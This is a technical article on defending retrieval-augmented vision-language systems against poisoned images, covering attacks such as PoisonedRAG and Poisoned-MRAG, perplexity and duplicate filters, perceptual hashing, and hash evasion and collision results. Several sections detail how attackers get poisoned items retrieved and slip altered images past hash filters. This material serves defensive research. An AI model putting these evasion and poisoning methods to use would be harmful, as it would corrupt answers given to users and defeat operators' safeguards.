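# Filtering poisoned images out of vector stores with duplicate detection and anomaly statistics

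## How images are stored, retrieved and poisoned

A vector store is a database that holds embeddings and returns the ones closest to a query. An embedding is the list of numbers that a neural encoder produces for an image or a text, and similar inputs get embeddings that are close together. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses a vector store to search a collection, then gives the results to an AI model along with the user's question. The model can then answer from material that is newer or more specialised than its training data.

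Many vector stores take in images from sites where outsiders can post, such as Wikipedia or shopping sites. An attacker can use these sites to add poisoned images, which are meant to be retrieved for chosen queries and change the system's answers. The store's operator can check for copies, unnatural-looking pixels, embeddings in odd positions and images that are retrieved for too many different queries. Most of this work began with text, where researchers have tested filters far more thoroughly.

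### From pixels to a ranked list

The best-known encoder for images is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has two neural networks, one for images and one for text, that produce embeddings of the same length (512 numbers in one common version). OpenAI trained them together on captioned images from the web. Each training step takes a batch of images and captions and adjusts the networks' weights slightly, to move each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and farther from those of the other captions. After enough steps, a photograph of a lighthouse and the words "a lighthouse at dusk" have embeddings that are close together, so a text query can find the image.

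The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the dot product (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results), and ‖a‖ is the length of embedding a. The value runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the two embeddings. Many stores rescale every embedding to length one on entry, so the dot product alone gives the same value. Ranking by the dot product without rescaling favors longer embeddings, which is one reason to monitor the embedding norm (the length before rescaling).

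To answer a query, the system embeds it, compares it with the items in the store and retrieves the k most similar, called the "top k", where k is small, often between three and ten. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and generates text, then receives the query and the k items. In many systems each item is an image with a caption or a paragraph attached, and the encoder merges the two into a single embedding.

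A toy example with two numbers per embedding shows how easily one added image can change the ranking. Suppose a user photographs a mushroom and asks whether it is edible, and the query's embedding is (0.60, 0.80). The store holds three genuine images, and an attacker adds a fourth.

| Image in the store | Embedding | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Death cap, with a caption that warns of its poison | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.96 |
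| Field mushroom | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.60 |
| Oak leaf | (−0.60, 0.80) | 0.28 |
| Attacker's image, with a caption naming an edible species | (0.69, 0.72) | 0.99 |

All four embeddings have length one, up to rounding, so the similarity is the dot product, which is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.96 for the death cap and 0.60 × 0.69 + 0.80 × 0.72 = 0.99 for the attacker's image. With k = 1, the model now receives the false caption instead of the warning. The genuine photograph is still in the store and its similarity is unchanged, but it now ranks second.

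With k = 2, the model would receive both captions and have to choose between them, unless the attacker planted a second image and filled both places. This is why many attacks add several items per query. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), the paper that introduced this kind of attack on text stores, planted five passages for each target question. Its answer success rate (the share of targeted queries for which the system gives the attacker's answer) was high when k was five or less, and fell as larger values of k brought in more genuine passages. At k = 50, with about a tenth of the retrieved text poisoned, the attack still succeeded on 41% of the target questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

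### The two conditions

A poisoned item has to do two jobs. The store must return it for the target query, and once returned it must lead the model to the attacker's answer. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, carried these conditions over from text to stores of image–text pairs. In their notation, for a query Q, a poisoned pair P, the attacker's answer A and the encoder f:

- Retrieval: Sim(f(Q), f(P)) > Sim(f(Q), f(D)) for every genuine item D in the store.
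- Generation: VLM(Q, P) = A, meaning that the vision-language model gives the answer A when P is the only item it receives.

The retrieval inequality is stricter than an attack requires. When k is three, a poisoned pair ranked third still reaches the model. The generation condition is too lenient, because it leaves out the genuine items that a deployed model will often receive alongside the poisoned one.

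Results from *PoisonedRAG* show that a poisoned passage must both be retrieved and lead the model to the attacker's answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine questions, passages from an older "corpus poisoning" attack filled 99% of the top five retrieval places but produced the attacker's answer only 1% of the time, because they did not support any particular answer. Strings optimised only to control the model's output were never retrieved and succeeded 2% of the time. The paper's own attack joins two pieces of text, one to get the passage retrieved and one to produce the attacker's answer. In the black-box version, where the attacker has no access to the retriever, the first piece is the target question copied word for word, and the second is a short false account written by GPT-4. This version filled 96% of the top five places and succeeded on 97% of the questions.

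Liu and colleagues used the image only to get the image-text pair retrieved and relied on the text to mislead. Against such an attack, an image filter can look only for whatever gets the pair retrieved, because the picture itself could be entirely truthful.

### What each attack leaves behind

Sorting attacks by the evidence they leave in the store is more useful than sorting them by algorithm, because the evidence determines which filters could detect them.

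- The attacker adds several copies of one image, which together fill the top k. An exact hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's bytes, catches these.
- The attacker adds perturbed variants of one image, each with slightly different pixel values. The bytes no longer match, so the operator needs a perceptual hash (a short code that differs little between images that look alike) or a comparison of embeddings. Pixel statistics may also pick up the perturbation.
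- The attacker adds one image whose embedding lies very close to a single query. It has no copies to match. Pixel statistics might catch it if the attacker moved the embedding by perturbation, and a check at query time might notice a similarity too high to be natural.
- The attacker places one image near the centre of a group of related queries, so that it ranks well for all of them. Checks on local density, which use the distances from an embedding to its nearest neighbours, are the natural tool.
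- The attacker adds one image that attracts nearly all queries, a so-called hub, which a count of how often the store returns each image should expose.
- The attacker makes a realistic edit of a genuine photograph, which a perceptual hash can match to the original if the store holds it, and which pixel statistics may well pass.

Real attacks can combine these patterns. For example, an attacker can place five perturbed variants of an image near one query, where both a perceptual hash and a density check could detect them. A single poisoned image near a single query looks hardest to detect, because the operator does not know which queries the attacker chose and any useful genuine image is also close to some query.

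### The two text filters behind the image filters

Hashing images descends from duplicate removal in text stores, and scoring how natural an image's pixels look has its counterpart in perplexity.

Perplexity measures how improbable a passage is under a language model. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, score a passage R of |R| words as

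f(R) = −(1/|R|) Σ log p(rᵢ | r₀, …, rᵢ₋₁)

that is, the average negative log-probability per word. Perplexity in the strict sense is the exponential of this average, which puts passages in the same order. If every word had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4; for a string of unrelated words it can run into the thousands. The operator scores every passage, chooses a threshold and removes whatever lies above it. The hope is that an attacker who tunes a passage word by word to please the retriever ends up with something close to gibberish.

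Duplicate removal is simpler. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns each passage into a fixed-length code. Identical passages get the same code, so the operator deletes the repeats. Changing one comma in a passage gives it a completely different code.

*PoisonedRAG* tested a perplexity filter and a duplicate filter, and neither helped much. Any perplexity threshold low enough to catch most of the poison also flagged a large share of the clean passages, probably because the poison was ordinary prose, with a normal question followed by fluent text from GPT-4. (Oddly, the paper says the perplexity scores came from OpenAI's cl100k_base, which is a tokeniser that splits text into pieces and assigns no probabilities.) Removing passages with matching SHA-256 hashes left the answer success rate unchanged to two decimals on all three datasets, because GPT-4 had worded each passage differently.

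Whole-passage perplexity did no better in later tests with a proper language model. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-2 and found that on Natural Questions the filter flagged 70% of clean passages but only 59% of poisoned ones, which is worse than flagging at random. Presumably machine-written poison is more predictable than much of the genuine text around it. Duplicate removal raised the share of target questions answered correctly from zero to between 13% and 21%, depending on the dataset, which still leaves most of the attack intact. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested 13 attacks against 7 defences, and its perplexity filter, which used Llama 2, barely changed how often attacks succeeded.

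Cheng and colleagues proposed a refinement that splits each passage in two and flags it if the halves differ too much in perplexity or if either half scores very high. It also flags passages suspiciously similar to the query. In their own test on Natural Questions, this missed 3.8% of the poisoned passages, with a false positive rate of 2.8%. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) examined what the filters were detecting. They ran ten defences on the passages from *PoisonedRAG*, then deleted the copied question from the start of each passage and ran them again. Of the shortened passages, 93% were still among the candidates retrieved for their target question, so the attacker loses little by making this edit. For comparison, they added a detector that only checks whether the passage contains the question's exact words. The table gives the share of poisoned passages each filter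 missed, with its false positive rate in brackets.

| Filter | Original passages | Question deleted | Medical poison from a template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (GPT-2) | 100% (0.5%) | 100% (0.5%) | 6.2% (0.0%) |
| Duplicates (exact hash and close embeddings) | 67.8% (0.5%) | 98.9% (0.9%) | 49.6% (0.0%) |
| Split-passage filter, re-implemented | 19.1% (6.5%) | 76.3% (6.1%) | 0.0% (11.5%) |
| Exact words of the question | 0.0% (2.5%) | 88.2% (2.3%) | 0.0% (0.5%) |

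The duplicate filter had apparently been matching passages through the question they shared, and it missed nearly all the poison once that question was removed. The split-passage filter also depended heavily on the shared question. A plain text search caught all of the original poison and flagged 2.5% of clean passages. The only published filter in the test that also caught all of it was the first stage of TrustRAG, which clusters the retrieved passages, and it flagged 14.9% of clean passages. A perplexity threshold catches the medical poison, which Kumar and Sahaym generated from a template, but padding the same poison with genuine prose defeated the threshold because the padding dominates the average.

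A detection rate can depend more on how the test poison was made than on the filter. Of 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, at least 8 used poison that contained the question, and 12 gave no false positive rate at the threshold the defence would use in practice. Tests of image filters are open to the same mistake. The visual equivalent of pasting in the question is planting the query's own photograph, and a filter tested only against that would probably look excellent.

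Newer attacks avoid the traits that duplicate removal and perplexity filters detect. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one passage per query, so duplicate removal has no second poisoned passage to compare it with. *Confundo* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned to write poisoned passages that read naturally, have low perplexity and remain effective when the system paraphrases or reranks.

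## Finding exact copies and near-duplicates when images arrive

Checking for duplicates is easiest when an image arrives, because operators only have to compare the new image with those already in the store. They usually start with the strictest comparison, which also takes the least compute.

1. Compute a cryptographic hash of the new file and look it up among the stored hashes. A match means an exact copy.
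2. Compute a perceptual hash and look for stored hashes that differ from it in only a few bits. This finds resized and recompressed versions.
3. Compute an embedding with a network trained to recognise copies, and look for very similar ones. This finds many of the crops and recoloured versions that step 2 misses.
4. Join the matching images into groups.
5. Apply a rule to each group, based on its size or how quickly it is growing, and admit, hold or remove its members.

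The first step, finding exact copies, usually uses SHA-256 hashes, as it does for text. Two different files practically never share a hash, so a match needs no human review. But changing even the date in a file's metadata changes its hash, so the copy is missed. Hashing the decoded pixels avoids this problem, though saving a photograph again as a JPEG usually changes the pixels too.

### How dHash and pHash compute their 64 bits

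A perceptual hash keeps only the coarse layout of an image, which resizing and recompression hardly alter. The simplest to understand is dHash ("difference hash"). As McKeown explains in *Beyond Hamming Distance* (2025), dHash shrinks the image to a greyscale version nine pixels wide and eight high, then compares each pixel with its neighbour. Each comparison gives one bit, which is 1 if brightness rises from left to right and 0 otherwise. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 bits.

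Suppose one row has the brightness values 40, 52, 61, 60, 75, 90, 88, 70 and 71. The differences between neighbouring pixels are +12, +9, −1, +15, +15, −2, −18 and +1. Writing 1 for each increase and 0 for each decrease gives the bits 11011001. Brightening every pixel by the same amount changes none of the bits. If recompression turns the 61 into 60 and the 60 into 61, only the third bit flips.

pHash works on wave patterns instead of neighbouring pixels. It shrinks the grey image to 32 × 32 pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform (DCT), the same operation that JPEG compression uses. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, write the transform of an image X as

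C = M X Mᵀ, with Mᵢⱼ = √(2/32) · Λᵢ · cos(π i (j + ½) / 32)

where i and j run from 0 to 31, Λ₀ is 1/√2 and every other Λᵢ is 1. Each number in C measures how strongly one pattern of light and dark waves is present in the image. The top-left corner of C holds the broadest patterns, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and the rest holds finer texture, where most compression noise ends up. pHash keeps an 8 × 8 block from that corner, takes the median of its 64 numbers and writes 1 for each number above the median and 0 for the others.

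Implementations differ in which entries of C they use. Jain and colleagues skip the first row and column, which include the image's average brightness. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), who used pHash to build *MONET*, an open dataset of 104 million image–text pairs, start the corner block at the first entry. These differences can change the hash, so an operator should hash the whole store with one library and rehash everything after switching to another.

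To compare two hashes, the operator counts the positions at which their bits differ. This count is the Hamming distance.

### PDQ and learned hashes

PDQ, which Meta released in 2019, is a larger version of pHash. It starts from a 64 × 64 image and keeps a 16 × 16 block of the DCT, which gives 256 bits. The extra bits make an accidental match between unrelated images less likely. If each bit were an independent coin toss, the share of differing bits would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n for an n-bit hash, or 0.063 for 64 bits and 0.031 for 256. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) compared about 50 million random pairs of photographs and found standard deviations very close to these, 0.065 for pHash and 0.032 for PDQ.

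The PDQ specification, as quoted in the pkg.go.dev documentation for a software port, recommends treating two hashes as a match when they differ in 31 bits or fewer, about 12% of the bits. PDQ also produces a quality score based on how much brightness varies across the image. The specification recommends discarding hashes that score 49 or lower, which should help with blank pages and plain backgrounds, since they have little structure to compare.

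Learned hashes replace the fixed formula with a neural network. Apple's NeuralHash, released in 2021, has only 96 bits, compared with 1,152 for Microsoft's older PhotoDNA (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, 2024). McKeown altered many images one region at a time and recorded which bits stopped being useful for matching. The affected bits formed regular patterns for dHash and pHash but looked like noise for NeuralHash, so NeuralHash's bits do not seem to correspond to places in the picture. NeuralHash is more robust to some ordinary edits. In McKeown and Buchanan's test, cropping 5% from each side changed 6% of its bits on average, compared with 17% for pHash and 33% for PDQ. Matching works much the same way as with other hashes. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) describes a typical system as comparing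 each new hash with registered reference hashes and accepting a match above a similarity threshold.

### Choosing how many bits may differ

The threshold should be high enough to include altered copies and low enough to exclude unrelated images. McKeown and Buchanan hashed 250,000 photographs before and after several common edits. Their pHash results, converted here from fractions to bits out of 64, show which edits a threshold can cover.

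| Edit | Average bits changed | Copies with an identical hash |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged to 150% | 0.1 | 94% |
| Saved as a JPEG at 30% quality | 0.3 | 84% |
| Reduced to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 1.6 | 39% |
| Small watermark added | 7.9 | 4.5% |
| 5% cropped from each side | 10.8 | 0.04% |
| 30-pixel black border added | 17.0 | 0% |
| Mirrored | 31.4 | 0% |

Allowing a distance of 10 covers nearly all the resized and recompressed copies and at least half of the cropped ones, whose median distance was exactly 10. Mirrored copies are out of reach, since two unrelated photographs also differ by 31.4 bits on average. (These are everyday edits. An attacker who designs a change to defeat the hash can do more with less visible damage.)

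For accidental matches, the simplest model treats each hash as 64 random bits. The chance that two such hashes differ in at most 10 places is

P(d ≤ 10) = [C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, 10)] / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁸

where C(64, i) counts the ways to choose i differing positions out of 64. That is about one pair in 100 million, which sounds safe. But a million images form about 500 billion pairs, so around 5,000 of them would match by accident. For pHash even this is too low. Because half the DCT numbers lie above the median, every hash has 32 ones (barring ties), and there are fewer such hashes to go round. Allowing for this raises the estimate to about 11,000 pairs.

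False matches are more common with real photographs than under either model. Jain and colleagues worked with 1.18 million images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, after removing about 8,500 duplicates. They repeatedly drew 100,000 images as a reference database and checked 500,000 others against it. The last column below gives the share of those 500,000 that falsely matched an image in the database. Its first two percentages are calculated from the paper's estimate of daily false matches among 4.5 billion shared images.

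| Largest distance allowed | Random hashes: matching pairs among a million images | Random hashes: chance that a new image matches one of 100,000 | ImageNet: share that matched one of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.00005% | about 0.04% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.1% | about 2% |
| 14 | 1.8 million | 30% | 73% |

The false positive rate also grows with the store. At a distance of 6, it rose to 0.17% when the database held 500,000 images.

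*Automatic Image Filtering on Social Networks Using Deep Learning and Perceptual Hashing* (2017) hashed 1,100 images, inspected every pair at distances from 0 to 20 by eye, and chose a threshold of 10 because accuracy fell sharply beyond it. The method is sound, but 1,100 images make only about 600,000 pairs, among which the random model predicts essentially no accidental matches at that distance. A store a thousand times larger has about a million times as many pairs, so the result cannot be carried over to it. An operator would do better to repeat the inspection on pairs drawn from the full store, concentrating on those near the proposed threshold.

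Jain and colleagues did such an inspection during their own clean-up, and the results favour the longer hash. They judged 1,339 of 1,404 PDQ matches at distances from 2 to 54 to be true duplicates, but only 151 of 842 at distances from 56 to 66. At 68 and 70, more than nine in ten of the matches they sampled were false. PDQ's recommended limit of 31 was therefore quite cautious for that collection.

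For a store of a million images, it seems reasonable to act automatically only on pHash matches at a distance of perhaps 2 or less, and to treat other matches up to a distance of 10 as candidates for a second check. The number of candidates reviewers can handle will also limit the upper threshold.

### Why unrelated photographs share hashes

After cleaning ImageNet with PDQ, Jain and colleagues ran pHash on the remaining images and got about 3,500 matches at a distance of 6 or less. Random hashes would have produced fewer than ten. They inspected all 84 matches at distances 0 and 2 and found 24 true duplicates. In samples of 100 matches from distances 4 and 6, 99% and 97% were false. PDQ had already removed most of the real duplicates, so these percentages overstate how often a pHash match is wrong in an uncleaned store. But the number of false matches is still hundreds of times what random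 hashes would produce.

McKeown and Buchanan's averages don't reveal this problem, because the average distance between unrelated photographs is almost exactly what random bits would produce. The problem is confined to a small minority of images with similar layouts. Many photographs have one object in the middle, a plain background or a horizon, and pHash discards most of what would tell them apart.

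Product shots are the clearest example of unrelated images with nearly identical pHashes. Aubin and colleagues show groups of unrelated images whose pHashes differ by a single bit. One group includes a pill icon, a shoe and an SD card, each centred on a white background. Another contains a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, all small against a uniform background. A shop's catalogue could contain thousands of such pictures, so a rule that flags large groups would flag the catalogue first.

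Logos and frames cause a similar problem by adding the same content to different pictures. When McKeown and Buchanan put a black border around every photograph, the average pHash distance between unrelated photographs fell from 31.4 bits to 27.4. With a watermark in the corner, it fell only to 30.1, but at least one pair of unrelated photographs ended up with identical hashes. A museum that frames all its scans, or a news agency that stamps its name on every picture, would therefore produce disproportionately many matches between unrelated images.

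### Searching embeddings and forming groups

The third step is to find copies that the perceptual hash missed. Aubin and colleagues used SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection), a network that turns an image into 512 numbers and is trained to place edited copies close together. They retrieved the 64 nearest neighbours of every image and treated a pair as near-duplicates if its cosine similarity was 0.75 or more. SSCD's developers recommend this threshold because 90% of the matches above it were correct on their benchmark. Aubin and colleagues checked it on their own data by inspecting pairs in bands 0.05 wide. Above 0.75 they consistently found crops, flips, colour changes and added watermarks, and below it they found different pictures of similar things. This step removed 5.22 million images that pHash had left.

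The operator can reuse the CLIP embeddings already computed for retrieval, but the threshold has to be higher. CLIP places images by what they depict, so two tourists' photographs of the same tower can be very close without either being a copy. *Pixelis* (2026), which keeps near-copies of its test images out of a search index, first removes anything within a pHash distance of 8 without further checks. It also requires a similarity of 0.93 on features from CLIP or DINO, a network trained on images alone. When only the embeddings find a match, it compares image structure before removing anything, to avoid discarding pictures that share a background but show different objects. Removing pHash matches without further checks may be fine for a small set of test images, but Jain and colleagues' figures suggest that it would discard many harmless images from a large store of product photographs.

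Embeddings have trouble with text. Aubin and colleagues found that two bar charts made from the same template had an SSCD similarity of 0.92, even though they reported unrelated data. The cruder method, pHash, correctly separated them, with a distance of 20 bits. Both methods wrongly matched two images that showed different quotations beside the same portrait, with an SSCD similarity of 0.91 and a pHash distance of 4 bits. A store of invoices or slides will contain many pairs like these.

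Perceptual hashes can also miss duplicates among scanned pages. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, found that scanner noise and slight distortion often give two scans of the same page different hashes. Copies of one form with different entries filled in also tend to get different hashes. The audit instead accepts a pair as duplicates only if their text similarity is at least 0.2 and at least 100 visual feature points match, thresholds tuned on pairs judged by hand. For documents, an operator probably needs a similar check that reads the text, because a false invoice can be identical to a genuine one except for the account number.

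Aubin and colleagues grouped matching pairs with union-find, which starts with every image in its own group and merges two groups whenever a member of one matches a member of the other. This catches series of edits in which the first and last versions no longer resemble each other, but it also lets mistakes spread. If A matches B and B matches C, all three land in one group even if A and C have nothing in common, so a few plain product shots can link hundreds of listings. Requiring a new image to match several existing members, or one fixed representative, would keep the groups tighter but miss some variants.

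Finding exact copies and near-duplicates doesn't require regrouping the whole store for every upload. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (2022) describes a system for more than 8 billion images that selects candidates using embeddings, checks them with a trained classifier and updates its results incrementally as images arrive.

### Deciding what to do with a group

Most tools for removing duplicates keep one image from each group. *Double Trouble?* (2024), a study of face datasets, calls this "preservative deduplication" and corrects false matches before deleting anything. This suits training data, where the goal is to save space without losing a picture. But when the group is an attack, it leaves a poisoned image in the store.

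Which copy the filter keeps also matters. Aubin and colleagues keep the one with the best resolution and aesthetic score. In a vector store, an attacker could exploit that rule to replace a genuine photograph with an enlarged copy that has a false caption. Deleting the entire group of duplicates is no safer, because an attacker could upload copies of a genuine image to have it removed. Keeping the copy that has been in the store longest avoids both problems. If every copy in the group is new, the operator can hold them all for review.

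A limit on group size has to be low to be useful, because an attacker needs only three images to fill the top three places for a query. A rule that triggers at ten images would miss this attack, but one that triggers at three would hold up many ordinary product listings. The speed of arrival may help separate attacks from ordinary listings, since three near-duplicates from new accounts within an hour are more suspicious than three from an established shop over a year. However, an attacker can spread the uploads out, and the first image of any group has nothing to match when it arrives. The operator therefore needs to be able to withdraw earlier images once later ones appear.

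There is little evidence on where to set either limit. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), which studies stores that take in new material continuously, notes that research on defences mostly uses collections that are fixed or built in batches. Such tests cannot measure how long a poisoned item stays available before a rule based on arrivals catches it.

### The duplicate-removal test in Poisoned-MRAG

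Liu and colleagues tested duplicate removal on stores of image–text pairs, using only exact SHA-256 hashes to find and remove repeats. Their attack added five poisoned pairs for each target query, and the system retrieved the top three pairs. One version of the attack reuses the query's own image in the poisoned pairs, while the other perturbs an image so that its embedding moves close to the query's. The tests used InfoSeek, with 481,782 pairs in the store, and OVEN, both datasets of questions about pictures.

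The following results are for the version that reuses the query image. Retrieval success is the share of the three retrieved pairs that are poisoned.

| Dataset | Retrieval success before | Retrieval success after | Answer success before | Answer success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| OVEN | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The filter deleted four of the five poisoned pairs, but the system kept retrieving the fifth. That pair filled one of the three retrieved places, which explains the fall to 0.33, so the figure does not mean the filter was two-thirds successful. Given one poisoned pair and two clean ones, the model still gave the attacker's answer to more than half the target queries on InfoSeek and more than three quarters on OVEN. In a system that retrieves only one item, the surviving copy could take the only place and the filter might achieve nothing.

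The perturbed-image attack was unaffected, because its slightly different pixel values left no identical files to match.

A perceptual hash might well have done better. If the attacker makes all five images from the same photograph, with changes as mild as recompression, their pHashes should differ by only a few bits and the images would form a group. Images made from five different photographs may not form a group. No published study appears to have run a perceptual hash on a poisoned image store to test either case. Recent attack papers have tried other defences. *Vis-Poison* (2026) used a forgery detector and checks on generated captions, and *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) included filters based on perplexity and on low similarity scores.

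The closest evidence comes from tests on text, not images. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) tested a filter that flags two passages if they share at least 60% of their combined distinct words. It caught 100% of the poisoned groups with nearly identical passages and 0% of those the attacker had reworded. Comparing embeddings did not solve the problem, because no threshold separated the two kinds of group as cleanly, and catching more reworded poison also meant flagging more clean text.

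## How altered images escape duplicate detection

A perceptual hash changes gradually as an image changes, so it can match a photograph to a recompressed copy. This also lets an attacker keep altering a copy until its hash is farther from the original's than the threshold allows. This technique, called evasion, gets poisoned variants into a vector store unnoticed. In a forced collision, the attacker instead alters an image until its hash matches that of an unrelated, harmless one, which makes the filter flag genuine images and wastes reviewers' time.

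### Why small changes are enough

pHash sets each bit by comparing the strength of one wave pattern in the image with the median strength. Some patterns are close to the median, so a slight change to the image flips their bits. JPEG compression mostly disturbs fine texture, which pHash ignores, but an attacker can put the whole change into the broad patterns that pHash keeps.

Jain and colleagues worked out how large such a change must be. They used a variant of pHash that keeps its 64 numbers instead of reducing them to bits, and measured the distance between two hashes as the length of their difference. If x is the shrunken 32 × 32 image written as a list of 1,024 numbers, the hash is Ax, where A is a matrix with 64 rows. The rows have length one and are at right angles to each other, so for any change δ

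‖A(x + δ) − Ax‖ = ‖Aδ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

The two sides are equal when δ consists only of patterns that the hash keeps. Moving the hash by a distance T therefore takes a change of length at least T. A well-chosen change of exactly that length is enough if it pushes no pixel past black or white. At the largest threshold in the study, 1.6, a change of that length spread over 1,024 pixels typically alters each pixel by 1.6/√1024 = 0.05 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or about 13 of 256 brightness levels.

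Learned hashes have no such simple formula, but in a white-box attack, the attacker has the network and can calculate which small pixel changes alter the hash most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the resulting hashes or match scores, and has to find useful changes by trial and error.

### Evasion rates and the cost of a higher threshold

In 2021, Jain and colleagues ran a black-box attack on pHash, dHash, PDQ and aHash. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs in each of ten runs, at three thresholds per hash. Every image escaped detection at every threshold, except one under aHash, which shrinks an image to 8 × 8 pixels and records which pixels are brighter than average.

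The table shows how many images escaped detection at the largest threshold with a typical change of 0.10 or less per pixel. The paper calls such changes imperceptible, which seems overstated because 0.10 is about 25 brightness levels. The last column converts the paper's estimates of daily false matches into percentages for a database of 100,000 images.

| Hash | Thresholds, in bits | Escaped the largest threshold with a change of 0.10 or less | Ordinary images falsely matched at each threshold |
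|---|---|---|---|
| pHash | 6, 10, 14 of 64 | 83.5% | 0.04%, 2%, 73% |
| aHash | 3, 5, 7 of 64 | 86.8% | 4%, 11%, 24% |
| dHash | 4, 9, 12 of 64 | 95.3% | 0.07%, 2%, 18% |
| PDQ | 70, 85, 90 of 256 | 73.4% | 0.02%, 3%, 36% |

Raising the threshold forces the attacker to change the image somewhat more, but false matches increase much faster. Even PDQ's lowest threshold here is more than twice the recommended limit of 31 bits, so PDQ is easier to evade at the recommended limit than at any of these thresholds.

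With 500,000 images in the database and the largest threshold, only 3.4% of the altered images escaped pHash entirely, and 23.4% escaped PDQ. These figures are weak evidence for high thresholds, because the rest were caught only by happening to resemble some other image in the database. Under pHash, most ordinary images do too at that threshold.

Madden and colleagues argued in 2024 that such studies had exaggerated the danger by giving attackers unlimited attempts. They attacked 100 ImageNet photographs, allowing about 5,000 queries per image and a typical change below 0.10. The table gives the success rate of the best of their six attacks.

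| Share of bits that had to change | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 100% | 10% | 77% |
| 30% | 92% | 1% | 28% |
| 40% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Madden and colleagues concluded that PDQ and NeuralHash were robust, judging the hashes mainly by the 30% row because most pairs of unrelated images differ by more than that. In a large store, a threshold that loose would produce too many false matches. PDQ's recommended limit is 12% of its bits, where the success rate would be between 64% and 10%.

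The limit on queries is also doubtful for a vector store. It makes sense when the hash function is secret, as PhotoDNA's is, but pHash and PDQ are public, so an attacker can run them on their own computer without limit. Madden and colleagues report that the 2021 attack on PDQ used up to 8 million queries per image. The same objection applies to their proposed defence, which flips a tenth of the hash's bits at random. It cut the success rate of the best attack on PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%, but an attacker with their own copy of the hash function never sees the flipped bits.

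Ordinary edits can get an image past duplicate detection without any queries. When Madden and colleagues rotated 1,000 photographs by random angles, at least 30% of the hash bits changed for every image under PhotoDNA and PDQ, and for 96% of images under NeuralHash. Darkening the corners changed at least 30% of the bits for 94% of images under PhotoDNA, 44% under PDQ and 57% under NeuralHash.

In these tests, an altered image only had to avoid a hash match and still look much like the original. A poisoned image must also keep an embedding that the store will retrieve, which neither study measured. A small change made to avoid a hash match probably changes an ordinary photograph's embedding only slightly, but it could undo a perturbation the attacker had tuned to a particular query.

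### Forced collisions

A collision is harder to produce than an evasion, because the attacker has to make the hash match one particular value instead of just changing it enough to avoid a match. Dolhansky and Ferrer (2020), in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, altered unrelated images until they had exactly the same hash as a chosen one. They point out that hashing has several steps and that a collision at an early step carries through to the end. For example, if two images are identical after the hash function shrinks them, every later step produces the same output for both.

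Their attack used the hash function's gradients, and for some time the evidence for black-box collisions was weaker. In Madden and colleagues' test, no image came within 10% of the target's bits on any of the three hashes. They contrast this with *Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023), for which they give success rates of 83% on PhotoDNA and 100% on PDQ. Those attacks only had to come within 30% of the target's bits. They took 2 million queries for PhotoDNA and 600,000 for PDQ, and changed each pixel by an average of 0.19 and 0.42 respectively. A 30% difference is far outside the recommended limit for a PDQ match, and a change of 0.42 would be obvious to anyone who looked. More recently, *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel) reported black-box collisions in both NeuralHash and PhotoDNA.

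The damage from a collision depends on what the operator does after a match. Keeping the oldest image in each group stops an attacker from using a collision to remove a genuine photograph already in the store. But an attacker could first add an image that collides with a well-known photograph not yet in the store, which would block the genuine one when it arrived. Looking at both pictures before rejecting either would expose the trick, since they would show different things.

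Running two hash functions side by side should make both evasion and collision harder, though perhaps not by much. *Atkscopes* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a unified attack on perceptual hashing that perturbs images at several resolutions, and such perturbations can carry over from one hash system to another.

### Strengthening learned hashes without retraining

The best recent defence results come from *Double Down on Defense*, published in August 2026. Its system, DualShield, adds two protections to an existing learned hash. It compares two images many times, adding random noise to both, and takes the majority result, so a single perturbation is less likely to decide the outcome. It also "hardens" each reference image before publication by slightly altering its pixels so that later copies match it more strongly.

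The researchers tested eight learned hashes on 300 image pairs each, counting two images as a match if at most 20% of their hash bits differed. The black-box attacker could make 1,500 queries. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the hashes and three sizes of change.

| Defence | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| Noise during matching | 43.8% | 18.0% |
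| Noise and hardened references | 11.8% | 1.3% |

With both protections, the white-box attack succeeded 0.09% of the time when the typical change per pixel value was about 0.05. The rate rose to 4.6% at 0.10 and 30.8% at 0.20, where the damage to the image is easy to see.

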